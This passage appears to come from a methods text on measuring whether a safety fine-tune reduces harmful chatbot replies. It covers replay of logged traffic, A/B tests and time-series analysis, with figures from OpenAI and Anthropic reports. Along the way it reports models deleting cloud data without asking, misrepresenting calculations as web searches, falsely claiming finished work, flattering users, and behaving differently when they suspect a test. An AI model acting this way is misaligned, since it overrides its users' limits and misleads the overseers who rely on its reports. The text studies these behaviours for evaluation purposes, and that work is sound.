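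Model outputs are partly random, so the same model may give a harmful reply to a prefix once and a harmless one the next time. Generating several replies per prefix averages out some of this noise, but it doesn't add requests to the sample. Five replies to each of 20,000 prefixes therefore give a less precise estimate than one reply to each of 100,000.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model, includes a matched comparison. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, once with GPT-6 Astra and once with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's. The gap of 39 is nearly four standard errors if no task was flagged for both models, and more if some were.

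But Astra's written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. That is reassuring, though the exclusion can't catch suspicions that a model didn't write down.

### Splitting the change with a two-by-two table

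Williams and colleagues write $r(X \to Y)$ for the rate of misbehaviour when model $X$ answers prefixes from the deployment of model $Y$. With an old model $O$ and a new model $N$, there are four such rates. For the invented assistant, per 100,000 replies, they are:

| | Before-period traffic | After-period traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | $r(O \to O)$ = 99.5 | $r(O \to N)$ = 169.2 |
| New model | $r(N \to O)$ = 79.6 | $r(N \to N)$ = 135.4 |

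The total change runs from the top left to the bottom right. Adding and subtracting $r(N \to O)$ splits it into two parts:

$$r(N \to N) - r(O \to O) = \underbrace{r(N \to O) - r(O \to O)}_{\text{model effect on old traffic}} + \underbrace{r(N \to N) - r(N \to O)}_{\text{traffic effect under new model}}$$

The model effect on old traffic is −19.9 and the traffic effect under the new model is +55.8, which add up to the rise of 35.9. The other route, through the top right cell, gives a traffic effect of +69.7 under the old model and a model effect of −33.8 on new traffic. Kitagawa's rate effect is the average of the two model effects, and the mix effect is the average of the two traffic effects.

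The four numbers match those from standardisation because the invented data have no hidden differences within strata. With real data, replay measures all four without sorting requests into strata. A developer can fill only the left column before release. After release, it can also fill the right column if it has kept a working copy of the old model.

The identity holds exactly for replayed rates. Production rates can differ from them, because a replay never reproduces the conditions of real service perfectly. If $P_O$ and $P_N$ are the two production rates, then

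$$P_N - P_O = \text{model effect} + \text{traffic effect} + [P_N - r(N \to N)] - [P_O - r(O \to O)]$$

The last two terms measure how far each model's replayed rate on its own traffic differs from its production rate. They cancel if the difference is the same for both models. A developer should therefore replay the old model too, rather than compare the new model's replayed rate with the old model's logged rate.

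### OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI uses replay mainly to forecast how a model will behave after release, and calls the method deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues tested it on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. For each new model, they replayed conversations from its predecessor's deployment and later compared the forecast with the model's actual rate in production. A GPT-5 grader with fixed instructions labelled the last reply in each conversation for 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others were kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as lying about a tool's results.

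The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were the strictest test. Williams and colleagues registered them in March 2026, before the model's release. After improving the replay software, they revised the forecasts in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the production results.

For nine categories of disallowed content, they also compared replay with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", production conversations chosen because they had drawn bad replies. Thirteen of the rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, compared with 7 for the challenging prompts.

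That comparison slightly overstates replay's advantage. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed any test item, so the test couldn't show a change in either direction. Without those three cases, replay was right on 9 out of 10 and the challenging prompts on 7 out of 10. Over all 27 changes, large and small, replay was right on 20 and the challenging prompts on 16. Replay still does better, but the number of cases is small.

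The forecasts of exact rates were useful but rough. OpenAI reports that their median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7. Williams and colleagues had predicted that replay would be more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same as under the previous model. The GPT-5.4 results did not support this (p = 0.66). Replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better.

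The simple forecast did well because many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Replay had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. The simple forecast can't help a developer find out whether a safety fine-tune had an effect, because copying the old model's rate assumes that it had none.

Replay's errors have two possible sources, and Williams and colleagues separated them for GPT-5.4:

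- **Environment error** is the gap between GPT-5.4's production rate and its rate when it answers its own recorded conversations again. The requests are the same, so apart from chance, only the replay conditions can differ.
- **Prefix error** is the traffic effect from the two-by-two table: the gap, never more than a factor of about 2.5, between GPT-5.4's replayed rates on GPT-5.2's conversations and on its own.

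The largest errors came from the environment. The worst was for calculator hacking, OpenAI's name for passing off a calculation as a web search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and production had 35.2, about 21 times as many. GPT-5.2's production rate had been 11.0, so replay predicted a large drop in a behaviour that became about three times as common. Williams and colleagues suspect that the environment errors came mostly from generating replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT, a mismatch they have since corrected.

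Later work at OpenAI does more to keep these errors out of the comparison. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and compared the two replays. It predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that bad replies in mental-health conversations would fall by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. The median environment error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. A factor of 1.5 is larger than the effect of many fine-tunes, so replaying the old model too is essential.

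### Sexual content in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2

Replay got the direction wrong for only one of the 13 large changes in disallowed content. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the production rate of sexual content rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000, but replay showed a fall from 56.2 to 37.8.

To interpret these figures, we need to know which model answered which conversations. The second replay figure, 37.8, is GPT-5.2 answering GPT-5.1's conversations. We can tell because the corresponding figure for GPT-5.4 is 92.1, which Williams and colleagues describe elsewhere as GPT-5.4 answering GPT-5.2's conversations. They don't define the first figure, but it is most likely the older model answering its own conversations. If so, the first figure in the next comparison, 100.3, is GPT-5.2 answering its own conversations, and three of the four cells are known:

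| Sexual content per 100,000 | GPT-5.1's traffic | GPT-5.2's traffic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, replayed | 56.2 | not reported |
| GPT-5.2, replayed | 37.8 | 100.3 |
| Production rate | 53.0 | 88.7 |

On this reading, the model effect on old traffic is −18.4, a fall of about a third, and the traffic effect under the new model is +62.5. GPT-5.2 would then have behaved better than its predecessor on the same requests while the overall rate went up, as happened with the invented assistant.

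Some evidence supports this reading. In all nine categories of disallowed content, the figure that seems to come from GPT-5.2's own conversations is closer to its production rate than the forecast from GPT-5.1's conversations is. For help with violent wrongdoing, for example, the forecast was 6.2, the later replay figure was 26.2 and the production rate was 24.9.

But the later replay would also be closer if OpenAI had improved its replay software between the two runs, and the team did change that software during the project. A change that moved the rates in every category in the same direction can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2's replayed rate rose in five categories and fell in four, but a change that affected each category differently could be. Updates to the model's standing instructions could also explain the result. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference for sexual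 content, because the two rates correspond to roughly 76 and 200 harmful replies if each replay used about 200,000 conversations, as the production samples did.

If the traffic did change, GPT-5.2 may have caused some of the traffic effect. The prefixes from its deployment contain its own earlier replies. If its second reply was mildly explicit, the user may have asked for more sexual content in the third message.

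OpenAI could narrow down the cause by running both models on both sets of conversations with the same version of the software. If GPT-5.1's rate also jumped on GPT-5.2's traffic, the likely cause would be the requests or the replies already in the conversations. Without that measurement, we can't securely conclude that GPT-5.2 was safer or less safe on sexual content.

The same table suggests that environment errors don't always cancel out. In production, harassment rose from 32.0 per 100,000 with GPT-5 to 70.4 with GPT-5.1. When each model again answered what appear to be its own conversations, the rates were 27.5 and 34.2. Replay therefore reproduced 86% of GPT-5's production rate but only 49% of GPT-5.1's, and it showed an increase of 24% instead of 120%. A developer can check for this problem by replaying each model on its own traffic and comparing the resulting rates with those in production.

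### Replay with public conversations

Outsiders can't replay private conversations, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5-series models answer 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting rates differed from production rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would do better in production 63.9% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so a WildChat replay gives real but weak evidence about any single comparison.

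*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. In 95% of cases, the WildChat estimate fell within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish common failures from very rare ones, but not to detect a fine-tune cutting harm by a fifth. The paper also ranked the models within each category by their WildChat estimates and by their production rates. The average rank correlation was 0.57, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

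The estimates were much worse for behaviour that depends on tools or long tasks. In six such categories, including calculator hacking and false claims of finished work, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. WildChat contains little tool use and few long tasks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either, which graders use to judge whether the model meant to deceive. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

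Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat conversations, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that uses invented scenarios, and for these the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. They warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this check can't rule out that bias.

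An outsider checking a safety fine-tune can therefore replay WildChat through the old and new models, if the developer still offers both. This would give the model effect for requests from 2023 and 2024. It would not show how the developer's own traffic had changed, and a rare harm might hardly appear. With 100,000 conversations, a behaviour has to occur in about 3 of every 100,000 replies to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

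### Crediting the safety training

A replay shows whether the new model is safer on the same requests, but not what made it safer. New releases often combine safety training with a different architecture, new data and greater general ability. To attribute an improvement to the safety training, a developer needs to compare two models that differ only in that training.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) makes both kinds of comparison to study a change in how OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI trained older models to judge whether a request was acceptable and then either comply fully or refuse. The new method, safe-completion training, penalises unsafe content in the reply and otherwise rewards helpfulness. If a user asks for the exact current needed to ignite a firework charge, a model trained this way might withhold the numbers but explain which safety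 standards apply.

The researchers took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and had each model answer every prompt four times. A classifier sorted the prompts by the user's intent into benign, dual-use (possibly innocent) and malicious, without seeing the reply under test. An automated grader then judged whether each reply was safe.

One comparison used two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe replies more often on benign, dual-use and malicious prompts, with gains of 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. The other comparison used two experimental models, one trained to refuse and one trained on safe completion. They had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and otherwise the same training data. In this controlled pair, safe-completion training made replies to dual-use prompts safer but left safety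 on benign and malicious prompts about the same.

The large gain on malicious prompts between o3 and GPT-5 therefore doesn't seem to come from the training method alone. GPT-5's greater ability may have contributed, or the method may work better in a stronger model, as Yuan and colleagues suggest. In the controlled pair, safety even fell slightly on malicious prompts about illegal activity, though the extra failures were probably less severe.

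Human reviewers found a similar difference between the two comparisons. Three to five of them judged each pair of replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, with the models' names hidden and the replies in random order.

| Human ratings | Safe replies, older method | Safe replies, safe completion | Gain in average safety score (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | 87% | 90% | 0.06 |
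| o3 and GPT-5 | 85% | 90% | 0.13 |

The average score rose about half as much in the controlled pair. The controlled models were smaller relatives of o3 and may have responded to the training differently, so this doesn't prove that half of GPT-5's improvement came from the new method. But it shows how much a comparison of two releases could overstate the effect of one change.

On 620 prompts about biological risks, GPT-5 was substantially safer than o3, but the two controlled models were equally safe. Someone who compared only the released models would probably have credited the new safety training with an improvement that the controlled experiment did not reproduce.

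A developer who wants to attribute a change to a safety fine-tune should therefore save a copy of the model from just before that fine-tune, or train a version without it. Replaying the same traffic through that model and the new one isolates the fine-tune's effect. Comparing the new model with the previous release shows only whether the whole update made replies safer.

### Tests built from past failures

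Replaying only conversations that went wrong favours the new model. Developers are tempted to do this because severe requests are rare and it saves a great deal of computing and grading.

Anthropic used a test of this kind for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it should be frank. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance and 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic identified the kinds of pushback from users that tended to lead to sycophantic replies and built training scenarios from them. It then took real conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic, gave part of each to the new models and graded what they wrote next. In relationship conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6.

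Testing only on conversations where the old model behaved badly can make an unchanged model appear to improve. Suppose the old model answers 1,000 relationship conversations, with a 10% chance of being sycophantic in half of them and a 40% chance in the other half. It gives about 50 + 200 = 250 sycophantic replies, and the developer turns those 250 conversations into a test. If the same model answers them again, it will be sycophantic in about 5 + 80 = 85 of them, so the measured rate drops from 100% to 34%.

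Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Some of the 250 conversations got into the test only because the old model happened to give a harmful reply, which it might not do again. A developer can remove this error by also generating new replies from the old model and comparing their harmful-reply rate, 34%, with the new model's rate.

A second bias remains even with new replies, because a model looks worse on a test built from its own failures. Suppose two models are each sycophantic in a fixed set of 250 of the 1,000 conversations, and the two sets share only 100 conversations. On a test built from the old model's failures, the old model is sycophantic in 100% of conversations and the new one in 40%. On a test built from the new model's failures, the rates are reversed, even though the two models are equally sycophantic across all 1,000 conversations.

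How much this affected Anthropic's result depends on what share of the test conversations came from Opus 4.6 rather than other earlier models. Users had also chosen to share these conversations through the feedback button, so the sample may not be typical even of sycophantic conversations. Some of the improvement is probably real, since sycophancy fell across all kinds of guidance even though the new training data covered only relationships. Anthropic says it can't make causal claims about how much those data contributed, because many other things changed between the models.

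The test conversations also contained sycophantic replies that were presented to the new model as its own. Anthropic compares this to steering a ship that is already moving, because Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation. These replies make the test harder for every model and so raise the measured rates, but they don't correct for a selection of conversations that favours the newer model.

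OpenAI acknowledges the same problem in its GPT-6 Astra report. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often than Astra in a jailbreak test, but OpenAI says this was expected because the prompts had been designed to break earlier models. An improvement on selected prompts can also be much larger than the improvement in ordinary traffic. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the failure rate on hateful content fell from 15.9% to 2.1% on OpenAI's challenging prompts, a factor of almost 8. In production, it fell from 38.0 to 17.8 per 100,000, a factor of about 2.

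Selecting conversations by the severity of the request is a fairer way to get more harmful replies from a limited budget. The developer can replay every conversation with a severe request but only one in a hundred benign ones, then weight the results to match the actual mix of requests. This favours neither model as long as the severity label doesn't depend on how either model replied. Conversations that went wrong are still useful for checking whether a known failure has gone away, but they can't show how much harm fell overall.

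### What replay leaves out

Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to train on their data. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with file attachments and traffic from other companies' products built on OpenAI's models. People may well prefer a temporary chat for a question about suicide or drugs, so the sample may contain too few of the requests that matter most. Removing personal details from the conversations can also distort the results. In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI suspects that this step led to false reports of fabricated facts and may have affected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 differently.

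OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure harms that happen less than once in 200,000 messages. Concentrating the sample on severe requests helps with rare harms that come from requests that look severe, but not with a disastrous reply to a request that looks ordinary.

**Other safeguards.** The replays for GPT-5.5 tested the model without the filters and other protections used in production, so OpenAI expected lower rates there. Testing the model alone helps isolate the effect of a fine-tune. But if a filter already blocked most of the replies that the fine-tune improved, users will see a smaller change than the replay measured.

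**Tools.** A model that searches the web, edits files or sends messages depends on things outside the conversation. A web page may have changed since the original request, and a folder may no longer exist. Letting an untested model use live systems could also cause the damage the developer is trying to predict. For coding tasks, OpenAI has another model simulate the tools' responses. It gives that model a copy of the code from the time of the task, the original conversation, records of past tool use and read-only access to some services.

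Williams and colleagues tested how realistic this was by asking GPT-5.4 to pick the real run from a real and a simulated one. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% with it, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. In later tests, the figure was 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra, so the simulation is good but still detectable. Some evidence also suggests that its results hold in practice. Replays of coding tasks indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' use of the model.

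Replaying recorded conversations through the new model can understate the reduction in harmful replies, because users wrote every message after the first in response to the old model. Suppose 1,000 people each send one severe request. The old model gives 50 of them a harmful reply. Those 50 people ask for more detail, and it provides that detail to 30 of them, for a total of 80 harmful replies. The new model would give 40 harmful first replies and answer half of follow-up requests harmfully. A replay still includes all 50 recorded follow-ups, so it counts 40 + 25 = 65 harmful replies, a fall of 19%. In real use, only 40 people would have a harmful reply to follow up, so the total would be 40 + 20 = 60, a fall of 25%.

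Replay can also err in the other direction, because it leaves out people who rephrase a request after the new model refuses it. Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts, though they describe those experiments as preliminary. They measured harm per reply, not per user.

A developer can reduce the problem by replaying only first messages and letting a simulated user continue each conversation. OpenAI runs tests with simulated users for mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, but designs them to be adversarial. In the mental-health test, the share of replies that broke OpenAI's policy fell by 95%, from 18.0% with GPT-5.5 to 0.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The replay of ordinary traffic predicted a smaller improvement in mental-health conversations, of roughly 40%, and is the better guide to how much difference the public will notice.

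Conversations recorded before the release can't show how people react to the new model, for instance by sharing a new jailbreak or leaving. They also lack new uses that people try only because the new model is more capable. Rates also vary from week to week, so using the most recent traffic helps with gradual changes, but it doesn't capture reactions to the new model. To include those reactions in the estimate, a developer has to let real people use both models.

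## Comparing models on live traffic through experiments and staged rollouts

Online services usually test a change on live users with an A/B test. The company splits users at random into two groups, called arms, and gives each a different version during the same weeks. For a safety fine-tune, one arm keeps the old model and the other gets the new one. Users react to the model they have, so the results include the retries and departures that a replay leaves out.

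### Why random assignment balances the requests

If a developer randomly assigns each person to a model, the assignment can't depend on that person's language, mood or intentions. Each model gets about the same proportion of nurses and of people planning an overdose, even if the developer can't tell them apart. A school holiday or a frightening news story affects both groups, because both models are in service at the same time.

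Let $Z$ be 1 for users in the new model's arm and 0 for users in the old model's arm, and let $N$ be the number of harmful replies a user receives. The coin toss is independent of $N_0$ and $N_1$, the numbers that user would receive under each model, so

$$E[N \mid Z=1] - E[N \mid Z=0] = E[N_1 - N_0]$$

The developer can count everything on the left, and the right side is the total effect. The developer had to assume exchangeability when adjusting logged rates, but here the coin toss produces it. One arm can still get somewhat more severe requests by chance, though this imbalance tends to shrink as the arms grow.

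An A/B test of the invented assistant in the after period would measure harm rates of about 169.2 per 100,000 for the old model and 135.4 for the new one, provided users sent both models the same messages. Standardisation could estimate the old model's rate but not measure it.

The developer can randomise messages, conversations or users. If it randomises messages, the new model will often continue a conversation that the old one started. If it randomises conversations, a person refused by the new model can reach the old one by starting a new chat. Randomising users keeps each retry in the same arm as the refusal that caused it. In the earlier example where refused users kept trying, only randomising users would reliably detect the 50% rise in harmful replies per user.

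Most online experiments assign each user to one version and show them that version on every visit, as the textbook chapter *Introduction and Motivation* explains. For example, a fixed formula can turn each account number into a number from 0 to 99, and everyone below 50 gets the new model. The analysis should then also treat the user as the unit, because one persistent user can account for dozens of harmful replies, and counting those as independent events makes the result look more certain than it is.

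After the launch, the developer can keep a random 5% of users on the old model as a holdback group, so that the comparison runs longer than a short test. Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues warn in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* that short-term shifts in a metric may not predict a change's long-term impact. Users may take weeks to find a new jailbreak or grow dependent on a flattering assistant. People who haven't updated their app can't replace the random holdback group, because they probably use the assistant differently.

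### When another model takes over sensitive conversations

Users don't always get replies from the model assigned to their experimental arm. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, partly by the type of conversation. Users who exceed their usage limits get smaller versions of these models. Leaving out every conversation that went to another model can make the randomised arms no longer comparable.

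Suppose each arm has 2,000 severe conversations, 1,000 with explicit plans and 1,000 with hints. As before, the old model replies harmfully to 8% of the explicit plans and 2% of the hints, and the new model cuts both rates by a fifth. A router checks each conversation, including the assistant's earlier replies, and sends alarming ones to a stricter model that replies harmfully 1% of the time. The new model's calmer replies make its conversations look less alarming, so the router moves only 200 explicit conversations out of the new model's arm, compared with 600 out of the old model's.

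| Harmful replies per 100,000 severe conversations | Old model's arm | New model's arm | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the router switched off | 5,000 | 4,000 | −20% |
| Only conversations that stayed with the arm's own model | 3,714 | 3,733 | almost none |
| All conversations, counted by assignment | 2,900 | 3,460 | +19% |

The middle row compares different kinds of requests, because the router removed three times as many explicit conversations from one arm as from the other. The last row counts every conversation in the arm the user was assigned by coin toss, whichever model replied. Clinical researchers call this an intention-to-treat analysis. It shows that the new model, though safer on every type of request, would expose users to more harm if launched with this router. The developer should adjust the router before launch. To measure the effect of the fine-tune alone, the developer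 can replay the same conversations without the router.

An analysis of every assigned user can miss an effect because many of them never send a sensitive message. Chen, Liu and Xu (2018), in *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments*, show that an analysis limited to users whom a change could have affected has more power to detect an effect. *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022) explains that the comparison stays valid if the assignment doesn't affect who qualifies. The developer could therefore compare only the users whose first message after assignment was severe, since they wrote it before seeing a reply from either arm.

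### Pooling days with different shares

Developers usually start a new model on a small share of traffic and increase it if nothing goes wrong. Even if randomisation is perfect each day, combining the days' data can reverse the result. *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web* (Crook et al., 2009) illustrates this with the conversion rate (the share of visitors who take a desired action, such as making a purchase) of a website that has a million visitors a day.

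| | Friday (1% get the new version) | Saturday (50% get it) | Both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 20,000 of 990,000 (2.02%) | 5,000 of 500,000 (1.00%) | 25,000 of 1,490,000 (1.68%) |
| New version | 230 of 10,000 (2.30%) | 6,000 of 500,000 (1.20%) | 6,230 of 510,000 (1.22%) |

The new version has a higher conversion rate than the old version on each day but a lower rate overall. This happens because nearly all of the new version's visitors came on Saturday, when both versions had low conversion rates, while about two thirds of the old version's visitors came on Friday.

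The same can happen to the invented assistant. Suppose it gives a million replies in each of two weeks. In the first week, requests have the old mix and the new model gives 5% of the replies. In the second, requests have the new, heavier mix and the new model gives half. Over both weeks, the old model's harm rate is 123.5 per 100,000 replies and the new model's is 130.3. The new model looks 5% worse, although its harm rate was 20% lower in each week.

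To avoid this, the developer can compare the arms within each day and average the daily differences, so that each day has the same weight for both models. It can also choose a control group the same size as the new model's arm at every stage and exclude the remaining users from the analysis.

### Missing users

A sample ratio mismatch occurs when the proportions of users in the arms differ from those the developer planned. Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* reports that about 6% of the company's A/B tests have one. Before LinkedIn automated its checks, Chen and colleagues found bias in about 10% of its experiments limited to affected users.

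The usual check is a chi-square test. If $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the observed numbers of users and $E_0$ and $E_1$ the planned ones, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n_0-E_0)^2}{E_0} + \frac{(n_1-E_1)^2}{E_1}$$

Suppose the developer planned to split a million users equally but finds 502,000 in one arm and 498,000 in the other. The chi-squared statistic is 16, which gives a p-value of about 0.00006. Microsoft doesn't show an experiment's results if this p-value is below 0.0005, so this experiment would fail the check.

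Even a difference of 4,000 users could matter. If 2% of users send severe requests, each arm should have about 10,000 of them, and the missing 4,000 could be a large part of that group. Microsoft warns that missing users are often the ones a change affected most. When its MSN site increased the number of cards in an image carousel from 12 to 16, engagement seemed to fall because some users engaged so much with the new version that a filter mistook them for bots and removed them from the data. After Microsoft fixed this, the result reversed.

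An abuse filter could similarly bias a test of a safety fine-tune. People who get refusals may send the same request many times, and the filter may suspend their accounts or remove their data from the analysis. The new model's arm would then lose many of its most severe requests, making the model look safer than it is. The developer should keep these users in the analysis and count every response they received before any suspension.

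Other users leave by choice. Suppose each arm has 200 people who would each send ten severe requests in a month, and both models reply harmfully to 5% of such requests. The old model's arm has 100 harmful replies. In the new model's arm, half of these people dislike the model's tone and leave after one severe request. That arm has 1,100 severe requests and 55 harmful replies, so harmful replies per assigned user in this group fall by 45%, though the new model is no safer. The figure is correct for this service but leaves out any harmful replies that people who left receive from other chatbots. A developer should report the number of departures alongside the harm rate, especially among people whose first message was severe.

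The treatment can also move people out of the group under study. LinkedIn tested job recommendations on members whom a classifier had labelled as passive job seekers. The better recommendations led some members to look at more job pages, so the classifier relabelled them as active and they dropped out of the experiment. A developer that tests a fine-tune only on "users at risk" faces the same problem if a classifier updates that label from recent conversations. The developer should finalize the list of at-risk users before assigning anyone to a model.

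### Carry-over and second accounts

The effects of one stage of an experiment can carry over into the next. LinkedIn's improved "People You May Know" feature made members return more often, so the arms no longer had the planned proportions after the first stage. Chen and colleagues recommend reassigning users at random and counting from the start of the new stage. If first-time users are balanced but returning users are not, the imbalance probably arose after people entered the experiment.

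Effects can carry over in more ways with an assistant than with a website, because old conversations and saved memories can contain the old model's replies. A person who moves to the new model may continue a conversation in which the old model had already encouraged a delusion. Randomly reassigning users spreads this history evenly between the arms but doesn't erase it. The developer can also analyse new users separately, since neither model has influenced them yet.

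People determined to misuse an assistant may open a second account. Suppose each arm has 100 people who want the same forbidden instructions. The old model gives them to 10 people and the new model to 5. The new model's firmer refusals lead 40 people to open a second account, and random assignment puts 20 of these accounts in each arm. These accounts get 2 more harmful replies from the old model and 1 more from the new model. The developer counts 12 harmful replies from the old model and 6 from the new model, a reduction of 50%.

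If everyone had the new model, all 40 would face it again, and the total would be 5 + 2 = 7 harmful replies. If everyone had the old model, the total would be 10. A full launch would therefore reduce harmful replies by 30%, so the experiment overstates the benefit. The sample ratio check wouldn't reveal this, because each arm has 120 accounts.

Assigning by device or payment method keeps some users' second accounts in the same arm as their first. Assigning whole countries also limits the spread of shared jailbreaks, but a few dozen countries are much less likely than millions of users to split into comparable groups.

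### The GPT-4o sycophancy tests

A well-designed A/B test can still miss a harm that it doesn't measure. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that the company finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

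OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, tracking thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies and patterns of use. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that employees called this version HH, and that users in the test preferred its replies and were more likely to return each day. Neither account suggests that the randomisation failed, so people probably did like HH better, at least for a while.

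The problem was the choice of outcomes. The update's training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the A/B test partly measured something the training had already encouraged. People tend to like flattery, so sycophancy itself could improve a model's results on these measures. Daily return was no safer a measure. In an earlier study by OpenAI and MIT, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this doesn't show that heavy use caused them.

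OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected to its excessive validation. OpenAI released the update anyway because results from users were positive. In an earlier post, which the blogger Willison quotes, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Grading a random sample of replies from each arm for sycophancy would probably have revealed the problem, since users noticed it almost immediately. For rarer harms, a small test may not produce enough harmful replies to show a difference. A short test is also unlikely to detect harm that develops over weeks of conversation. Before the experiment, a developer should therefore decide which harms to look for and check that the test is large and long enough to detect them.

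### Withholding a safety fix

A randomised test of a safety fine-tune leaves some users with a model that the developer believes is more harmful. If the invented assistant gives 100 million replies a day, a 5% holdback group receives 5 million. At the after-period rates, the group as a whole gets about 1,700 more harmful replies a day than it would from the new model. These users probably don't know they are part of an experiment.

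The main reason to run the test is that the developer may be wrong about the new model. OpenAI released HH because it expected an improvement, and a safety fine-tune can also backfire by making people retry or by confusing a router. Releasing the model to everyone at once also experiments on users, but without a control group. Most developers already release new models gradually for technical reasons, so some users have to wait anyway, and choosing them at random doesn't make the wait longer.

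This argument weakens as evidence accumulates. If replay already shows that the new model gives far fewer harmful replies to suicidal users, leaving some of them on the old model for another month is hard to defend. A holdback is easier to justify when the harm is mild, such as excessive praise for a business plan, or when the developer has real doubts about how users will react.

The developer can send all users who show signs of crisis to the safer model and randomise everyone else. The experiment then no longer covers crisis conversations, so the developer has to rely on replay for those. If detecting a crisis depends on the assistant's replies, this exception can create the routing problem described earlier, so the analysis should count each person under the model they were assigned. The developer should also decide in advance how large a difference between the models would end the test.

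### Interrupted time series

Many rollouts have no random control group. The developer may switch everyone in one evening, or start with paying subscribers, who differ from other users. With a sudden switch, it can use an interrupted time series, which fits the trend before the launch, extends it forward and compares it with what happened. A common version is

$$H_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 D_t + \beta_3 (t-T) D_t + \varepsilon_t$$

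where $H_t$ is the harm rate in week $t$, $T$ is the week of the launch and $D_t$ is 0 before it and 1 from then on. The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the earlier trend, $\beta_2$ is the jump at the launch, $\beta_3$ is the change in slope and $\varepsilon_t$ is random variation.

Suppose the invented assistant's harm rate per 100,000 was 93.5, 97.5, 101.5 and 105.5 in the four weeks before the launch, an average of 99.5. Extending that trend gives an expected average of 115.5 for the next four weeks. The observed average is 135.4, so the developer would conclude that the fine-tune raised the rate by about 20. But severe requests increased faster than the earlier trend suggested, and the old model's rate would have been 169.2, so the fine-tune actually lowered the rate by about 34.

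An interrupted time series can therefore account for gradual changes in requests, but not for an abrupt change around the launch. It works better with standardised rates. If a changing mix of requests caused the whole earlier trend, the weekly rate standardised to the old mix would stay at 99.5 until the launch and then drop to 79.6.

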